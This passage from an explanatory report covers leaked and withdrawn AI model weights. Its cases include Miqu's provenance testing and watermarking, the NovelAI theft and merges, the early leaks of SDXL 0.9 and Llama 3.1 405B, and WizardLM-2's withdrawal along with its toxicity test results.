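A random pairing of four units would preserve their order 1 time in 24, so a match would be little evidence that the models are related. But even a weak correlation across tens of thousands of units is very unlikely to arise by chance. The program turns each layer's correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the models were independent. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

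Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B with three other models of the same shape. For Miqu, the combined p-value was at the floor of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can store at full precision. It was 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin-70B, a model for financial work, both ordinary results for unrelated models.

They used a version of Miqu called miqu-1-70b-pytorch, a name shared by a hobbyist's conversion of the quantised leak. The rounding from quantisation didn't hide the relationship, because it changes each weight slightly and rarely makes one row look more like a different row.

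The test also did well on smaller models whose history was known. Among 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it gave extremely low p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of these models was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Meta built Code Llama from Llama 2 and trained the original LLaMA separately, yet Llama 2's predictions were closer to the original LLaMA's than to Code Llama's. This is another reason not to rely much on the resemblance between Miqu's answers and Mistral Medium's.

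The result supports Mensch's account that Miqu came from Llama 2. It doesn't show that Mistral did the retraining, because anyone with enough computing power could have retrained Llama 2. The main evidence that Mistral did it is Mensch's own statement.

Someone could hide a model's origin from the simple test by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In Llama models, each hidden unit calculates two numbers from the same input, using two separate rows of weights, and multiplies them together. Anyone who shuffles one set of rows must shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The second test therefore pairs the units of the two models twice, once for each calculation, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still recognised a relative of Llama 2 when the researchers replaced each of its 32 layers, one at a time, with a newly trained one.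 Miqu's low p-value on the simple test implies that nobody had shuffled its hidden units.

### What the watermark could prove

Mensch did not explain how Mistral had watermarked the model. One method is to slightly alter each customer's copy of the weights, which Meta doesn't seem to have done for LLaMA.

Suppose a developer selects a million weights and draws up a secret list of pluses and minuses for each customer. It moves each weight up or down, as the list dictates, by 1% of the typical error that quantisation will later cause. Nobody could spot such a change in a single weight. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights, multiplies each difference by the customer's plus or minus, and adds up the results. The rounding errors mostly cancel, and because the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number, they leave only around 1,000 times the typical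 error. The deliberate changes all add up in the same direction, to 10,000 times the typical error. With the wrong customer's list, they would mostly cancel too. The watermark therefore survives quantisation if the rounding errors are more or less random.

Another method is to train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase. The developer could then check a suspicious model through a chat window, without having its files.

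Either kind of watermark, like the download link in the LLaMA torrent, can show whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. To find the person, Mistral would also have needed the customer's records or a confession. Mensch's description of the leaker suggests that Mistral knew more than the customer's name, but he didn't say how it had found out. A watermark is also less convincing to outsiders than to the developer, because the developer knows the secret list and could have made the marked copy itself. A developer can reduce that doubt by giving the list to a third party before sending out the model.

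The watermark could not stop anyone from running, copying or changing Miqu. It could prevent leaks mainly by deterring recipients, who would have to know about it and fear the consequences. The employee who leaked Miqu either didn't know about the watermark or wasn't deterred by the prospect of being traced.

Miqu's leaker, like LLaMA's, has not been publicly identified, even though a watermark is harder to remove than LLaMA's download link. Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and nobody else appears to have done so since. The miqudev account was still active four days after his statement, when it replied "No desu, only miqu" in a thread that desuAnon had titled *desu* on the model's page. Miqudev may have been someone to whom the employee had passed the files, rather than the employee.

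### An emotional intelligence test, and GPT-4

Much of the early excitement about Miqu came from one test. On 30 January, a user called N8 Programs ran the 4-bit file at home and reported a score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, higher than Mistral Medium's, according to TechBriefly (2024). The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* says that, in the first results, GPT-4 was the only model to beat Miqu on one benchmark.

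Paech (2023) designed EQ-Bench to test how well language models understand emotions. The model reads a dialogue and predicts how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. For example, if a woman learns that her brother has sold their mother's piano, the model might have to rate her anger, sadness and relief. The original version had only 60 questions, all in English. Even so, Paech found that models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which suggests that the test measures general ability as well as emotional understanding.

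On MMLU itself, Miqu scored well below GPT-4. The Hugging Face page for 152334H's converted version gives 74.0% without worked examples and 75.5% with five, while OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 with five. The difference between Miqu's results on the two tests shows the risk of judging a model by one short benchmark. Even with a correlation of 0.97 across many models, a particular model can still do unusually well on one of the tests.

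Other results were mixed. The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open-weight model, on most tests. TechBriefly wrote that Miqu did not outperform Mixtral in a different set of tests, on which Mixtral had a perfect score. Miqu was probably among the best models that anyone could download in January 2024, but its lead over legal alternatives such as Mixtral, which was free for any use, was much smaller than LLaMA's had been.

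*The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) lists four new models that approached or passed GPT-4 on benchmarks in the four weeks before 8 March. One was Mistral Large, whose weights Mistral did not release. In April, Meta published the weights of Llama 3 70B, which gave hobbyists another strong model of Miqu's size, this time with clear ownership.

### Converting the files back to 16 bits

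People could immediately run the leaked files with llama.cpp, but they couldn't easily fine-tune them. Most training software didn't read the files' format, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't work on weights stored in so few bits. Hobbyists therefore converted the model back to 16 bits.

To convert the file, the program multiplies each stored whole number by its scale and saves the result in 16 bits. With a scale of 0.02, a weight stored as 4 becomes 0.08. The original weight might have been 0.087 or 0.074, because quantisation stores both as 4. The 16-bit file can hold more digits, but the conversion cannot recover the ones that quantisation removed.

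The user alpindale published a conversion first. 152334H then made another from the 5-bit file, the most precise of the three, in a repository opened on 30 January 2024. 152334H described the new version as "rotated less wrongly" than alpindale's. Labonne called it "a good unquantized version", but only its format was unquantized, and the weights still contained all the rounding errors of the 5-bit file.

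152334H checked the conversion by giving both versions the same prompt, a request for "high camp prose" about a catgirl. The replies matched for the first 22 words and then diverged. This can happen even when the weights agree, because different programs do the arithmetic slightly differently. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and each later word depends on the ones before it.

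The lost precision mattered little in practice, because a good 5-bit format preserves nearly all of a model's ability. Fine-tuning the converted model could make it better at a new task, but could not recover the original weights in Mistral's 138 GB version.

### Fine-tunes and merges

The first derivatives appeared within a day of the conversion. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) page dates the model to 31 January, the same day as Mensch's statement. Its creators, Undi and IkariDev, described it as a quick experiment to see how well Miqu could be fine-tuned. Another fine-tune was Senku, and its creator reported an EQ-Bench score of 84.89 on Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* page, slightly above the 83.5 that had started the excitement. The test is so short that the difference could easily be due to chance.

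Many users merged Miqu with other models by combining two sets of weights number by number, which takes no training and very little computing. On 29 February, a user called sophosympatheia published Midnight-Miqu, a merge of 152334H's version with Midnight Rose, a model for role play and fiction. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024) explains that the aim was to keep Midnight Rose's writing style and add Miqu's ability to handle long texts. The method, called SLERP, treats each set of weights as a direction in space and picks a point on the arc between the two.

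This works only if the models are closely related. In two models trained separately, the hidden units at the same position do different things, and averaging them produces nonsense. Miqu and Midnight Rose both descended from Llama 2 70B, so their units were still in matching order. Because Mistral had started from Meta's weights, its leaked model was compatible with a large collection of hobbyist models. The successful merges were also an informal version of the test that Zhu and colleagues ran a year later.

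Some users stacked layers instead of averaging them. The recipe on Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* page takes layers 1 to 40 of Miqu, then layers 21 to 60, then layers 41 to 80. The result has 120 layers instead of 80 and about 103 billion weights, none of them newly trained. Text passes through the middle layers, 21 to 60, twice. The 120-billion-weight model on Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* page alternates overlapping groups of layers from Miqu and another Llama 2 derivative. These enlarged models needed at least 50% more memory than Miqu.

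People soon began merging models that were themselves merges. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* page describes the next version of sophosympatheia's model as a combination of the first Midnight-Miqu with a model called Tess, built on 152334H's conversion. The page for that conversion eventually listed 102 derivatives, including 25 fine-tunes, 50 merges, 13 adapters and 14 quantised versions. The true number is probably higher, because the list includes only models on Hugging Face whose pages name 152334H's version as their source.

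### Mistral's request for credit

Mensch, the head of Mistral, responded on Hugging Face by proposing a change to the leaker's page, though press reports described his response as a comment. The proposal, titled "Might consider attribution", inserted the words "Leaked from" under the heading, followed by a huge letter M made of block characters. miqudev accepted it, and the page's text grew from 477 bytes to 8.53 kB. The discussion below the proposal reached 106 comments. The LLaMA leak a year earlier had also involved a proposed edit, in which an outsider suggested adding a torrent of the model to Meta's project page.

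Mistral doesn't appear to have sent Hugging Face a takedown notice. A user asked the site to remove the model, arguing in a Hugging Face thread titled *Ethical issue(s)* that this would show respect for Mistral and avoid setting a precedent that would discourage companies from sharing. Most of the replies were hostile or joking. One person planned to share the files by torrent, and another promised to upload them again if they disappeared. Another advised Hugging Face's staff to ask Mistral before doing anything, as the company didn't seem to mind.

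Mensch gave no public reason for leaving the files alone, but several seem plausible. The model was old, and he had told people to "stay tuned" for better ones. Mistral depended on the goodwill of developers who used its open models, and many of them were delighted with Miqu. A takedown notice would also have achieved little after the first few days, because people already had the files and a user called safesign had put a complete duplicate on Hugging Face. Joking about credit also got Mistral some free publicity.

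Tolerating the leak was easier for Mistral than it would be for most companies. Models of similar ability were already free to download, so nobody seriously argued that Miqu was dangerous. Mistral's tolerance is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would do if its best private model leaked.

### Who could give permission to use Miqu

Miqu's legal position was more complicated than LLaMA's because two companies had worked on the weights. Meta's Llama 2 licence allowed Mistral to modify and redistribute the model if it gave recipients a copy of the licence. Under that licence, Mistral owned its changes as between the two companies. Users could accept Meta's terms for Meta's share of the work, but they could not get Mistral's permission as easily, because Mistral had licensed the model only to its customers and the leaker had no right to license it to anyone.

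Users raised this on the model's page. One wrote that without a licence the model was "proprietary by default" and that people couldn't legally use it.

Another commenter in the same Hugging Face thread asked Mensch to release this version openly, since hobbyists couldn't afford to train a base model. Mistral doesn't appear to have done so.

All of this assumes that copyright covers model weights, which no court had decided. If it doesn't, people who downloaded Miqu needed no copyright licence from either company. Mistral would still have had a contract with its customer, and might have sued the customer or the employee for breaking it. A trade secret claim against members of the public would have been difficult, partly because Mensch had written that Mistral distributed the model "quite openly". A defendant would have quoted that phrase, although Mensch also said the model went to a few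 selected customers.

The people who made derivatives had to put something in the licence field, and they came up with very different answers.

| Model | Licence its page gave |
|---|---|
| miqu-1-70b, the leak itself | None |
| 152334H's conversion | MIT, which allows almost any use; later "NOMERGE" |
| MiquMaid v1 | Creative Commons, non-commercial use only |
| Senku | Free for any use, but only the creator's own changes |
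| Midnight-Miqu v1.5 | Personal use only |

Senku's creator distinguished most carefully between their own work and Mistral's. According to Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 Safetensorsfix* page, Midnight-Miqu was restricted because the model came from a leak. Another derivative's licence file promised the "same license" as miqudev's original, which had no licence.

152334H's NOMERGE licence was the MIT licence with an added ban on merging the weights with those of other models. But 152334H had no rights in Mistral's weights, and the 50 merges listed on the same page suggest that few people took the ban seriously.

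Companies also offered these models to their users. Replicate, which runs models on its own servers, hosted a copy of MiquMaid uploaded by a user called spuuntries, and people ran it about 14,100 times. There is no sign that Mistral sent Replicate a legal notice, though such a business would have been an easy target for one.

### Whether the files are still online

miqudev's three files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025, more than a year after the leak. In May 2026, a site that mirrors Hugging Face's pages was still showing commands for downloading them. Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, still listed 152334H's version that June.

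Demand for Miqu and its derivatives has fallen sharply. Hugging Face's download counts normally cover the past month and include automated and repeated downloads. A mid-2024 listing showed 133,000 downloads for the leaked model, while Hugging Face's *llms* collection showed 712 in April 2025. Midnight-Miqu v1.5 stayed more popular, with 8,940 downloads on an October 2025 listing, probably because people who write fiction with these models liked its style and didn't need the newest model.

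## Three other leaks: NovelAI, Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B

At least three other well-known models have leaked, each by a different route. In October 2022, an intruder stole an image model from NovelAI, which sold access to the model and didn't release the weights itself until 22 months later. In mid-2023, Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 leaked from a gated release to researchers, a few weeks before the company openly released version 1.0. In July 2024, Meta's largest language model, Llama 3.1 405B, appeared on 4chan about a day before Meta published it.

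The time between a leak and the official release, or lead time, limits what the leak could have changed. Once a model is officially available, people who would have used a leaked copy can download the official one. The leak therefore affects only what they do before the release and what follows from that head start.

| Model | Leak | Official release of weights | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's first anime model | 6 October 2022 | 20 August 2024 | 684 days |
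| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | Early July 2023 | 26 July 2023, as version 1.0 | About 3 weeks, and at most 34 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | About a day |

Lead time is a better guide to a leak's effect when the developer had already announced its plans, as Stability AI and Meta had. NovelAI had announced no plan to publish its model, and may have eventually published it partly because so many people already had it. Without the leak, the public might have waited much longer than 22 months, or forever. But lead time can exaggerate a leak's effect if people could already download another model that was about as good.

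### The theft from NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service run by Anlatan, a Delaware company. It originally generated stories, and on 3 October 2022 it added an image generator that specialised in anime. The generator ran on a version of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI had published that August. Anlatan had fine-tuned this version on pictures from Danbooru, a site where fans repost and tag drawings, often without the artists' permission.

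Three days after the launch, NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had broken into Anlatan's GitHub repository and leaked its source code. The company doesn't appear to have explained how the intruder got in. Some accounts date the leak to 8 October, which may be when the files became widely known.

The intruder had taken weights as well as code. According to an anonymous *NovelAI Tutorial*, the files circulated as two torrents. Users copied the main file, animefull-final-pruned.ckpt, and a smaller companion file into a free program for running Stable Diffusion. The tutorial gave an eight-character checksum so that users could check they had the right model. An earlier version of the program had needed a patch to run the files properly, but its developer had since made the patch unnecessary.

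The model was small enough for home computers. On 10 October, four days after NovelAI's announcement, users reported that the program would start on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory, according to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a Chinese community guide. Because the model was a modified Stable Diffusion, its users already had most of the software they needed, whereas LLaMA's first users had to wait for someone to write software that would run it at home.

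### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111's software

The free program was Stable Diffusion web UI, written mainly by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. Soon after the leak, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks, small add-on networks that steer a model's pictures towards a style or subject by adjusting its internal calculations. NovelAI used hypernetworks, and the leak included several, so the new feature let people use them with the stolen model.

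Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, accused AUTOMATIC1111 of using stolen code. Moderators of the company's Stable Diffusion community on Discord asked the developer to remove the feature. They said NovelAI's main developers were certain the code was connected with the leak. AUTOMATIC1111 refused, and the community banned the developer.

novelai.dev also summarises AUTOMATIC1111's defence. The developer said the code was original and built on research that had been public for a long time, and pointed to a function that someone had posted openly in December 2021, ten months before the leak. That is good evidence that hypernetworks were not NovelAI's secret. It doesn't show that AUTOMATIC1111 never looked at the stolen code, although the accusers seem not to have published a convincing comparison either. The timing does suggest that AUTOMATIC1111 added the feature because of the leak.

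AUTOMATIC1111 also said that NovelAI had copied code from the web UI. Mostaque accepted this in a session that October, transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. But he said NovelAI had removed the code and apologised as soon as someone pointed it out, whereas AUTOMATIC1111 had not. He also cited messages he did not make public, so outsiders can't fully judge his decision.

Mostaque said Stability AI could not support leaked models or stolen code because of safety concerns and possible legal liability. But he had not asked GitHub to remove the web UI, and he told people who disagreed with the ban that they were free to form their own communities. The Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit dropped the program from its pinned guide on 13 October. People kept using the program, and AUTOMATIC1111 went on updating it daily. On 11 October, the program gained a setting that brought its pictures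 closer to those from NovelAI's service.

Stability AI could exclude AUTOMATIC1111 from its chat server, but it had no control over the program or the weights. The program contained none of NovelAI's weights, so removing it from GitHub would not have removed the stolen model.

### How merging spread and blurred the stolen weights

The stolen model soon became an ingredient in others. Hobbyists merged it with other image models, usually by averaging the weights. The formula for each weight is:

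merged weight = (1 − a) × weight in model A + a × weight in model B

The user chooses a value of a between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the two models contribute equally, and at 0.3, the result is closer to model A.

Suppose a weight is 0.200 in Stable Diffusion, 0.240 in NovelAI's version and 0.180 in a hobbyist's version. Merging the last two equally gives 0.210. Someone who sees only that number can't tell whether it came from merging 0.240 and 0.180, merging 0.230 and 0.190, or ordinary fine-tuning.

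As with Miqu later, the models can be merged because they share a base model, in this case Stable Diffusion. A user could combine NovelAI's ability to draw anime with another model's lighting or backgrounds, then publish the result under a new name.

Each further merge makes the origin harder to see. If someone merges the leaked model equally with an unrelated model, the result contains half of NovelAI's changes to Stable Diffusion. After a second such merge it contains a quarter, and after five about 3%. But the share stops falling if the other models also contain leaked weights. Merging two models that each contain a quarter of NovelAI's changes gives another model with a quarter. A popular model's weights can therefore end up in many other models without anyone adding them deliberately.

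Even the people who make merged models may not know what is in them. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user explained that they wanted to keep stolen weights out of their own fine-tuning. The model's creator replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have come in through a merge. They said they could not check because they had forgotten which models they had used. They promised to start from a cleaner model next time, but did not want to remake the current one because that would be expensive.

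Users accused the makers of several popular models of using the leaked weights. A complaint on the page of xyn-ai's *anything-v4.0* names that model and AbyssOrangeMix2. Its poster, crackedNovelailLEAKmodel, called the leaked model stolen goods and listed laws they thought the merges had broken. One hostile user's complaint doesn't establish what was in the files, but hobbyists commonly believed that most anime models built on early versions of Stable Diffusion contained some of NovelAI's work.

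It should be possible to test such claims. The comparison of hidden units that linked Miqu to Llama 2 would not help, since all of these models descend from Stable Diffusion and would count as relatives. But someone with copies of Stable Diffusion and the leaked model could estimate how much of NovelAI's fine-tuning a third model contains:

share = Σ (m − s)(n − s) / Σ (n − s)²

Here s is a weight in Stable Diffusion, n is the same weight in NovelAI's model, m is that weight in the suspected merge, and the sums run over all the weights. The result is 1 for the leaked model itself and 0.25 for a merge with a quarter of its changes, if the merge's other changes are unrelated to NovelAI's. With hundreds of millions of weights, unrelated changes would almost cancel out, so even a 1% share could be detectable.

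This test is imperfect because the other changes might be related. Two people who separately fine-tune the same model on Danbooru's pictures could move many weights in similar directions. A high share would be strong evidence of copying, but a low one could have an innocent explanation. Merging therefore makes the source harder to prove, particularly for ordinary users, but doesn't necessarily remove all trace of it.

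### Anlatan's takedown notices

Links to the leaked model began to fail within two weeks. On 19 October, novelai.dev reported that downloads were disappearing and asked readers with spare capacity to provide backups. It isn't clear who removed the downloads. In November, Anlatan sent several DMCA notices.

On 12 November, Anlatan complained to Google about at least two notebooks on Colab, a service for running programs on Google's computers. It said their owners were using them to distribute leaked NovelAI files. A Hugging Face thread with a Japanese title, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), quotes both notices as evidence against the merged model Anything v3.0. But neither notice mentions that model, and other users dismissed the thread as spam. Anlatan doesn't appear to have taken action against any of the well-known merges.

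On 30 November, Anlatan asked GitHub to remove a repository that helped people run the leaked model on graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan (2022) wrote that the repository's page linked to the stolen files, that the repository contained code copied from the company's private servers, and that this was the second time the same user had distributed its model and code. Anlatan listed 23 forks individually, whereas Meta later relied on a sample.

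Anlatan had a stronger copyright claim than Meta for at least part of what it wanted removed, because that part was a folder of private code written by its own programmers. Meta's complaint was about access to weights, which no person had written. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted some or all of the repository owners and gave them a chance to make changes, so an owner might have been able to keep a repository by deleting the code folder and the links.

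The notices came five to eight weeks after the leak and did not target the torrents. A converted copy called *animefull latest* has since been openly available on Hugging Face, where its page describes it as one of "the officially leaked models from NovelAI". It had 64 downloads in one month. As with LLaMA, takedowns made some copies harder to find but did not affect others.

### NovelAI releases the model itself

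NovelAI eventually published the stolen model, or something very close to it, when it uploaded *nai-anime-v1-full* to Hugging Face on 20 August. The page's history omits the year, but a suggestion by TheFresh (2024), *Update README.md*, shows that it was 2024 at the latest. NovelAI described the model as its oldest anime model, trained on its full dataset. That fits the leaked file's name, "animefull", but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two models.

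NovelAI allowed research and personal use but not commercial use. To keep the download small, it left out a part of the model that users could copy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It later released its second anime model, which it described as "old" but more capable.

An anonymous user guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, reports that NovelAI's second model never leaked and that its third, launched in November 2023, made much better pictures than the stolen one. The company built the third model on a newer version of Stable Diffusion and trained it on a large cluster of Nvidia H100 processors. NovelAI kept its business by improving its service faster than hobbyists could improve the stolen model.

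The leak also exposed NovelAI's methods. The guide uses the stolen code to explain that NovelAI had labelled each training picture with a shuffled selection of its Danbooru tags, and had left out comics and artists' names. Competitors could learn from this without using the weights. But Mostaque said that NovelAI had been about to publish its improvements to Stable Diffusion, probably within a week, and that it had released a list of them by the time of his talk. If so, the leak released the weights almost two years early but some of the technical knowledge only days early.

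### Stable Diffusion XL 0.9

Stability AI's own weights would soon leak too, as they had before. In the October 2022 session, Mostaque said the original Stable Diffusion had leaked when the company released it to academics. The company began that research release on 10 August 2022 and published the weights for everyone on 22 August, so they leaked at most 12 days early.

Stability AI used the same approach for Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 (SDXL 0.9), which it announced on 22 June 2023 as its most advanced image model. Anyone could use it immediately through ClipDrop, the company's website for editing and generating images. Researchers could apply for the weights, under terms that ruled out commercial use. Stability AI wanted their feedback before it finished the model, and said it would release version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

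SDXL 0.9 had two stages, one to make the picture and another to add fine detail. The main stage had 3.5 billion weights, and the whole system had 6.6 billion. At 2 bytes per weight, the main stage takes up about 7 GB and the whole system about 13 GB. Someone with a 100-megabit connection could download the whole system in under 20 minutes, and Stability AI had designed it to run on a modern home graphics card.

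By early July, people who had not applied were sharing the files. An approved applicant most likely leaked them, but nobody seems to have publicly identified the leaker. Researchers first received version 0.9 on 22 June, and Stability AI openly released version 1.0 on 26 July, so the leak came at most 34 days before the open release, and probably about three weeks before.

ClipDrop and then an API had already made SDXL 0.9 available to the public, but the leak let people run it privately, without the company's filters or fees, and start to fine-tune it. Stability AI was still changing the weights, so changes made by fine-tuning 0.9 could have different effects when applied to 1.0. Many hobbyists used the leaked files mainly to prepare their software and training methods for the 1.0 release.

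Stability AI doesn't appear to have taken legal action over the leak. Mostaque had already said the company could not support leaked models, but he had promised it would keep publishing its work. Suing people for using a model a few weeks early would have gained Stability AI little and might have angered the developers it relied on to build tools for version 1.0.

The open release came somewhat later than the mid-July target, so the leak doesn't seem to have made Stability AI hurry. The delay may have been unrelated to the leak, since software releases are often late.

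A gated release is less risky if it has a planned end. When Meta sent LLaMA to researchers, it had no public plan to open the weights to everyone, and the leak defeated the purpose of its controls. Stability AI needed its controls to hold for only about a month. Their failure left it somewhat less able to correct the model before the public received it, but the public was going to receive a very similar model anyway.

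That would have been a more serious loss if the researchers had found something dangerous. Stability AI could then have changed or cancelled version 1.0, but it could not have kept version 0.9 from the public. A company that gives outsiders the weights for final safety tests risks a leak that makes the results irrelevant. It could avoid much of this risk by widening access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

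### Llama 3.1 405B

The last of the three leaked models was by far the most capable. Dataconomy's *Leaked* (2024) recounts that Meta had released two versions of Llama 3 in April 2024 and said it was still training one with more than 400 billion weights. Three months later, while people were still waiting for that model, a torrent of Llama 3.1 405B appeared on 4chan.

NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* dates the first report of the leak to the early morning of 23 July, probably Beijing time, which would be the afternoon or evening of 22 July in the United States. Meta announced the model on 23 July, so the leak was about a day early at most.

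Accounts disagree about where the files came from. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* says someone "accidentally" exposed almost 820 GB of files in a Hugging Face repository. Longport, an investment site, traces the leak to a GitHub page belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. NewBeeNLP says a GitHub repository had disappeared by the time it wrote about the leak.

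The weights and the model's test results probably leaked separately, the weights from Hugging Face and the results from GitHub. Both became public before the announcement, and reports from that day often discuss them together. Microsoft might have prepared a page of scores on GitHub for the launch. The weights are unlikely to have been there, because GitHub normally rejects files larger than 100 MB, while Hugging Face is designed for large models.

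Either way, the leak seems to have happened during preparations for the launch. A company that wants to release a model on several services on the same day has to upload it in advance and often involve other companies. One wrong setting or one impatient person can then make it public early. It is unclear whether the exposure was an accident, and nobody has publicly identified the person who made the torrent.

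The leaked weights were almost certainly at full precision, unlike Miqu's. At 2 bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 GB, close to the reported size. Their size made them hard to use. The table shows how many processors with 80 GB of memory, a common size in data centres at the time, a user would need just to hold the weights.

| Bits per weight | Size | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|
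| 16 | 810 GB | 11 |
| 8 | 405 GB | 6 |
| About 4.5 | 228 GB | 3 |

The calculations for each reply need some memory on top of this. A typical server had eight such processors, so running the model at full precision took two servers. Longport reported that the model would not run on ordinary graphics cards and suggested it would suit companies and governments better than individual developers.

At 100 megabits per second, downloading the 820 GB model would take about 18 hours, which was most of the lead time. A home user who found the torrent at once and downloaded it at that speed might have finished a few hours before Meta's release, but would have had no computer that could run the model. An organisation with a connection ten times faster could have had the files in under two hours, but would still have gained less than a day.

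Meta went ahead with the launch and doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the leak or tried to have copies removed. Removing them would have made little sense, because Meta was about to offer the same weights to anyone who accepted its licence.

If Meta had intended to keep this model private, the leak would have been far more important than LLaMA's. Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, considered it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the best models available. The research group Epoch AI later combined many benchmarks into one index, and its *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the model a score of 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model ranked second of the 67 that Epoch AI was tracking when Meta released it, and has since fallen to 169th of 248.

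The leak did not weaken the model's safeguards much either. Meta recommended running the model with an external filter, Llama Guard, but users could leave it out whether they got the weights from 4chan on Monday or from Meta on Tuesday. In results that Notebookcheck reproduces from Meta's paper, the filter greatly reduced dangerous responses across 13 categories.

Until the torrent appeared, Meta could still have withheld Llama 3.1 405B by postponing the launch if a final test had revealed a serious problem. After the leak, a delay would have kept the model only from people who waited for the official release, because anyone who had downloaded the torrent would still have had it.

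## Models withdrawn by their makers after release

Developers sometimes withdraw a model after deliberately publishing its weights. In April 2024, a Microsoft team released a language model called WizardLM-2 and removed it within hours because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then other people had copies, and Microsoft never officially re-released it. Unlike with a leak, the developer controls the original download page and can close it, but the people who downloaded the files usually have a licence to pass them on.

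Four models that disappeared from their official pages between 2022 and 2025 had been online for very different lengths of time.

| Model | Published | Taken down | By whom | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | 3 June 2022 | Within about a week | Hugging Face | Potential harm |
| WizardLM-2 | 15 April 2024 | Hours later | Microsoft | Missed toxicity test |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 29 August 2024 | Runway | No longer maintained |
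| VibeVoice | 25 August 2025 | 4 or 5 September 2025 | Microsoft | Uses Microsoft had not intended |

### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft Research Asia's WizardLM team in Beijing announced three models with 7, 70 and 141 billion weights. The largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had published the week before. According to the team's original description, which survives on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, people who compared answers rated this model only slightly below one version of GPT-4. It came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files.

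Microsoft removed the models from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. A user wrote on Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page that the weights had disappeared about 20 minutes earlier and asked whether they would return. The team apologised and said it had not released a model for months, didn't know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again. Android Authority reproduces the same apology from a post on X dated 16 April.

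Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which quotes a report by The Information, says Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. This rule should have prevented the mistake, but the researchers could evidently upload the files without anyone checking for the board's approval.

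A few hours was long enough for copies to spread, though perhaps not among home users. At 2 bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 282 GB, which takes more than six hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. A rented server with a connection ten times faster needs 38 minutes. By 16 April, alpindale, who had made the first 16-bit conversion of Miqu, had uploaded a full copy to Hugging Face, according to the file history of the *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page there. alpindale's page also links to a copy of the smallest model but not to the 70-billion-weight model, which the team may never have uploaded.

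404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several other people had reposted the files, and concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment. It doesn't appear to have asked anyone to delete a copy, and the Apache licence would have made that difficult, because it describes its permission as irrevocable. Microsoft could have argued that the researchers had no authority to grant a licence before the board approved the model. But the researchers had published it under the company's name, and people who downloaded it had no way of knowing that the board hadn't approved it.

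### Whether WizardLM-2 was toxic

The withdrawal made more people want the model. OctoAI, which sold access to hosted models, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers just before Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it there afterwards. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* described Reddit users "clamoring for the model they presumed was toxic". OctoAI then had Vijil, a testing company, run the kind of toxicity test that the researchers had missed.

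Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts in nine categories, most of them meant to provoke offensive replies, and used another model to detect toxic answers. Vijil also tested the Mixtral model the researchers had started from and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a smaller model that Mistral had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed in four categories and the average over all nine.

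| Category | Mixtral 8x22B, before fine-tuning | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 75.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 79.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 79.8 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Adversarial attacks | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Average of all nine | 89.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

OctoAI reported an average of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which made WizardLM-2 look clearly better. That figure seems to be an error, because the nine results OctoAI published for the smaller model average 98.5. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as polite as a chatbot Mistral already offered to everyone, and much more polite than its own base model. Its one weak result was on adversarial attacks, where it failed two of only 50 prompts.

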